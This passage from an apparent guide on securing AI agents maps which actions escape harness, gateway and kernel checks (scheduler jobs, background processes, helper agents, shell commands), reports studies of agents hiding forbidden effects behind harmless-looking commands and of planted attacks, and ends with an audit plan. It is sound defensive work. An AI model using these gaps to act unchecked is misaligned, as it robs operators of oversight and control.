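| The harness's own permission system | 5 | The tool, its arguments and the session |
| The harness's permission system and a gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
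| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | The values of the arguments |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and the history of each process |

The counts exclude routes that are checked in some installations but not others. For example, the harness checks a helper agent's actions only if the helper shares the main agent's tool-calling system or inherits its settings.

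Five routes escape every placement outside the kernel:

- file and network operations that the harness's own process performs directly
- requests that go through another program on the same machine
- work submitted to a scheduler
- background processes that outlive the tool call that started them
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

The scheduler matters most to the institute. A check can examine the command that submits a job, but the job runs later and outside the harness. Even a kernel control covers the job only if it monitors the place where the job runs.

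The derived table may be too pessimistic about the first of these routes. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's file tools as an example of this route, but the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a deny rule that stops those tools from reading a file. An operator should therefore treat the table as a list of things to test.

### What the test runs showed

To test the derivation, Toyoda and colleagues set up all eight placements, mostly with real products. Each run went like this:

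1. The test program sent one action that the policy had to deny. It continued only if the control refused the action and logged the refusal, because a control that has started may not be working yet.
2. It then made the harness carry out 15 fixed actions. No model took part, so every run had the same actions.
3. A separate sensor recorded what the kernel did.
4. The program compared the control's log with the kernel's record. It classed an action as checked if it had reached the control, bypassed if it took effect without doing so, and prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network block, had stopped it.

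Together, the harness's permission system and a gateway checked all seven calls to tool servers. The other eight actions took effect without any check. They wrote files, started programs, connected to the network and read credentials.

The kernel control, *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also checked seven of the 15 actions and stopped one. It missed all seven calls to tool servers and one kind of network message. A control in the kernel could in principle cover 13 routes, but a real product covers only the events its developers chose to monitor. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions the researchers tried.

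The harness and gateway checked exactly the seven calls that ActPlane missed. Combined, the controls would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although nobody ran them together.

The 15 actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the results for the other 11 come only from the derivation. The researchers drew up the list of routes in discussion with AI models, and it may be incomplete. "Checked" means only that an action reached a control, so a control that approved everything would score the same as one that made no mistakes.

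### More routes, less information

A kernel control covers the most routes but has the least information about each action. If the agent cancels a job, the harness has the tool's name, the job number and the conversation. The kernel control records that some program connected to the server's address, and that record would look much the same if the agent had only listed the jobs. It also records the activity of unrelated programs on the machine.

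The institute therefore needs a control closer to the operating system, such as a kernel control, to enforce a rule like "nothing the agent starts may write to the backup folder". A kernel control is badly suited to "cancel only Amara's jobs", so the institute needs the harness's check for that rule.

Combining placements outside the kernel doesn't solve this. Adding a gateway to the harness's permission system gives a second, more detailed record of some tool calls, but the number of checked routes stays at five. Blocking direct network connections helps because it closes a route that these controls can't check.

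Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane, which runs in the kernel, with three checks on tool calls. They replayed 190 short recordings of agents at work. In 114 of them, the agent broke a rule such as "run the tests before saving the code". ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, and the tool-call checks detected between 34% and 40%. All four did about equally well when the agent broke the rule openly. When a harmless-looking command hid the forbidden effect, the tool-call checks handled almost no cases correctly.

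ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 acceptable recordings, compared with 24 to 28 for the tool-call checks. Most of ActPlane's errors occurred because an AI agent had translated the written rules too broadly. In a second test, on workplace tasks, ActPlane stopped 78 of 106 unsafe outcomes. Some of the other 28 happened inside another service, such as a database, where ActPlane had nothing to monitor. The institute's scheduler and website are services of this kind.

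An operating system usually gives no reason when it refuses an action, which makes the refusal less useful to an agent. The agent complied after 98% of detected violations when ActPlane gave its reasons, but after only 31% when it didn't.

### Gaps in ordinary setups

Some gaps come from where a product runs its checks. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, runs input guardrails only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output. Suppose the institute splits its agent into a chain of three, where the first reads mail, the second manages jobs and the third writes posts. Neither kind of guardrail would run for the second agent, which can cancel jobs.

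Tool guardrails cover an action only if the developer attached them to the tool that performs it. According to OpenAI's documentation of the JavaScript version, they don't apply to tools that OpenAI hosts, to the built-in tools for shell commands and file changes, or to handovers from one agent to another. A developer could put a guardrail on the posting tool and forget that the agent can also post with a shell command. OpenAI's guide recommends human approval for shell commands.

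Users create other gaps. Many Claude Code users have written rules that approve shell commands in advance, and these rules are often very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% of them allow any command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python. Like the Python rules at OpenAI, these interpreter rules remove almost all protection. Auto mode suspends them, but they apply again as soon as the user leaves it. By design, auto mode's classifier also doesn't examine most edits in the project folder, and 51 out-of-scope edits went through this way in the stress test with similar targets.

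Delegation can hide a series of actions. If the institute sends a document to another company's translation agent, the institute's guardrails can examine the request and the answer, but not the actions the agent takes in between. Kachuee and colleagues point out that checks at this boundary can't undo effects that have already happened inside the other agent. The institute can limit the damage by sending only what the translator needs, and no passwords.

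Settings with similar names can also differ in what they cover. Zhu and colleagues tested a restriction on which folders an agent may use, with the same model in every product. In Codex, the restriction cut the rate of successful attacks from 100% to zero. In Claude Code, the rate was 97.5% with and without it. These results apply to particular settings and a small set of tasks, so they can't be used to rank the products.

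### Permissions that a check leaves open

An action can get past a check because the check permits more than the task needs. In *AJAR*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "open privilege". They measured it by testing five defenses on tool calls that an agent might have made but didn't.

In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The agent only needs to change one standing order to 1,200. It doesn't need to look up the account balance, set the rent to zero or redirect another payment to a stranger. Two of the defenses, Progent and AC4A, would have allowed the agent to set the rent to either 1,200 or zero, while CaMeL refused both changes.

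The researchers built 10,471 such tests from AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. They weighted each unneeded call by the harm it could do, from 1 for looking something up to 27 for an irreversible payment to someone else. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions. Its last row is a simple baseline, not one of the five defenses. Without any defense, the agents completed 86% to 92% of the tasks.

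| Defense | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96% | 74% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70% | 65% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90% | 88% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 72% | 51% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 30.1% | – | 89% |
| List of permitted tools, any arguments | 35.5% | 100% | – |

Progent and AC4A left almost the same amount open, but agents completed far more tasks with Progent. A check that stops agents from completing tasks therefore isn't necessarily tighter than one that lets them finish.

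Auto mode was the most permissive of the five defenses. This is partly because it is designed to block dangerous actions, so it shouldn't be expected to refuse an unnecessary balance check. But it also allowed the calls needed for 74 of 581 planted attacks (13%), compared with 3% to 8% for the other four defenses.

However, the test didn't suit auto mode well. The researchers had to instruct the agent to propose each call, and the agent didn't always do so. They also left out the earlier steps of the task, which the classifier would normally have received. When they put the instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because the user seemed to have asked for them.

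AgentDojo's own scoring confirms only 27% of the measure's labels, and the rest follow from the researchers' rules about what a task needs. The planted attacks also failed against the undefended agent, so the study can't show that a tighter check would have prevented harm. It does show why the institute should permit the agent to cancel only a named owner's jobs in a named queue, instead of permitting every use of the cancel tool.

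### An audit for the institute

The institute can look for unchecked routes in five steps:

1. **List every route to an effect.** Staff should start from the effects, such as a page appearing or a job stopping, and ask which programs, accounts and passwords within the agent's reach could cause each one. The list should include routes that the agent has never used.
2. **Mark the check on each route.** Staff should note what the check examines and whether it is on. Zhu and colleagues studied 40 coding products and found that about half of the security features they could confirm were off until the user turned them on.
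3. **Close or limit the routes without a check.** This can interfere with useful work. In their tests, blocking the network cut the rate of successful attacks from 57% to 1%, but the share of task requirements that the agents met fell from 91% to 66%. A list of permitted addresses is often a better choice.
4. **Send a known-bad test action down each route.** The policy must forbid the action, and it must do no harm if it goes through. Staff should first send an acceptable action the same way, since a broken connection can look like a successful block.
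5. **Look for routes missing from the list.** Staff can compare the checks' logs with the records of the systems that the agent affects. If the scheduler recorded 40 cancellations by the agent's account last month and the action check logged only 37, three cancellations went another way.

The first four steps might produce a table like this:

| Route | Check before the audit | Change | Test action |
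|---|---|---|---|
| Posting tool | Publication queue | None | Post a page that contains a dummy password |
| Network connection from a script | None | Permit only listed addresses | Contact an unlisted address that the institute owns |
| Cancel command | Action check with the scheduler's records | None | Cancel a dummy job that belongs to a test account |
| Job submitted to the scheduler | Only on the submission | Run it under an account that can write only to its own folder | Write a dummy file to another folder |
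| Background process | Only on the command that starts it | End all the agent's processes with the task | Leave a harmless timer running |
| Helper agent | Only on the handover | Give it the same checks and a more limited account | Have it try to cancel the dummy job |
| Edit in the project folder | None | None, because Git can restore the file | Spoil a dummy file and restore it |

For each test, staff should confirm that the action had no effect and record which control stopped it. One successful block is little evidence that the other routes are covered. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* suggests an exercise in which a deny rule protects a file containing a dummy secret. The rule stops Claude's file tool, but a script can still open the file. After the user turns on the sandbox, the operating system blocks the script as well. The last step is to work out which programs on the machine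 could still read the file.

One test per route is enough for a fixed rule, but a model should get the same test several times. The defenses in Sharma and colleagues' study repeated only 91% to 98% of their decisions on identical input.

Zhu and colleagues recommend repeating such tests after any change to an agent's tools or permissions. The institute should also repeat them after each harness update and whenever someone stores a new password on the agent's machine.
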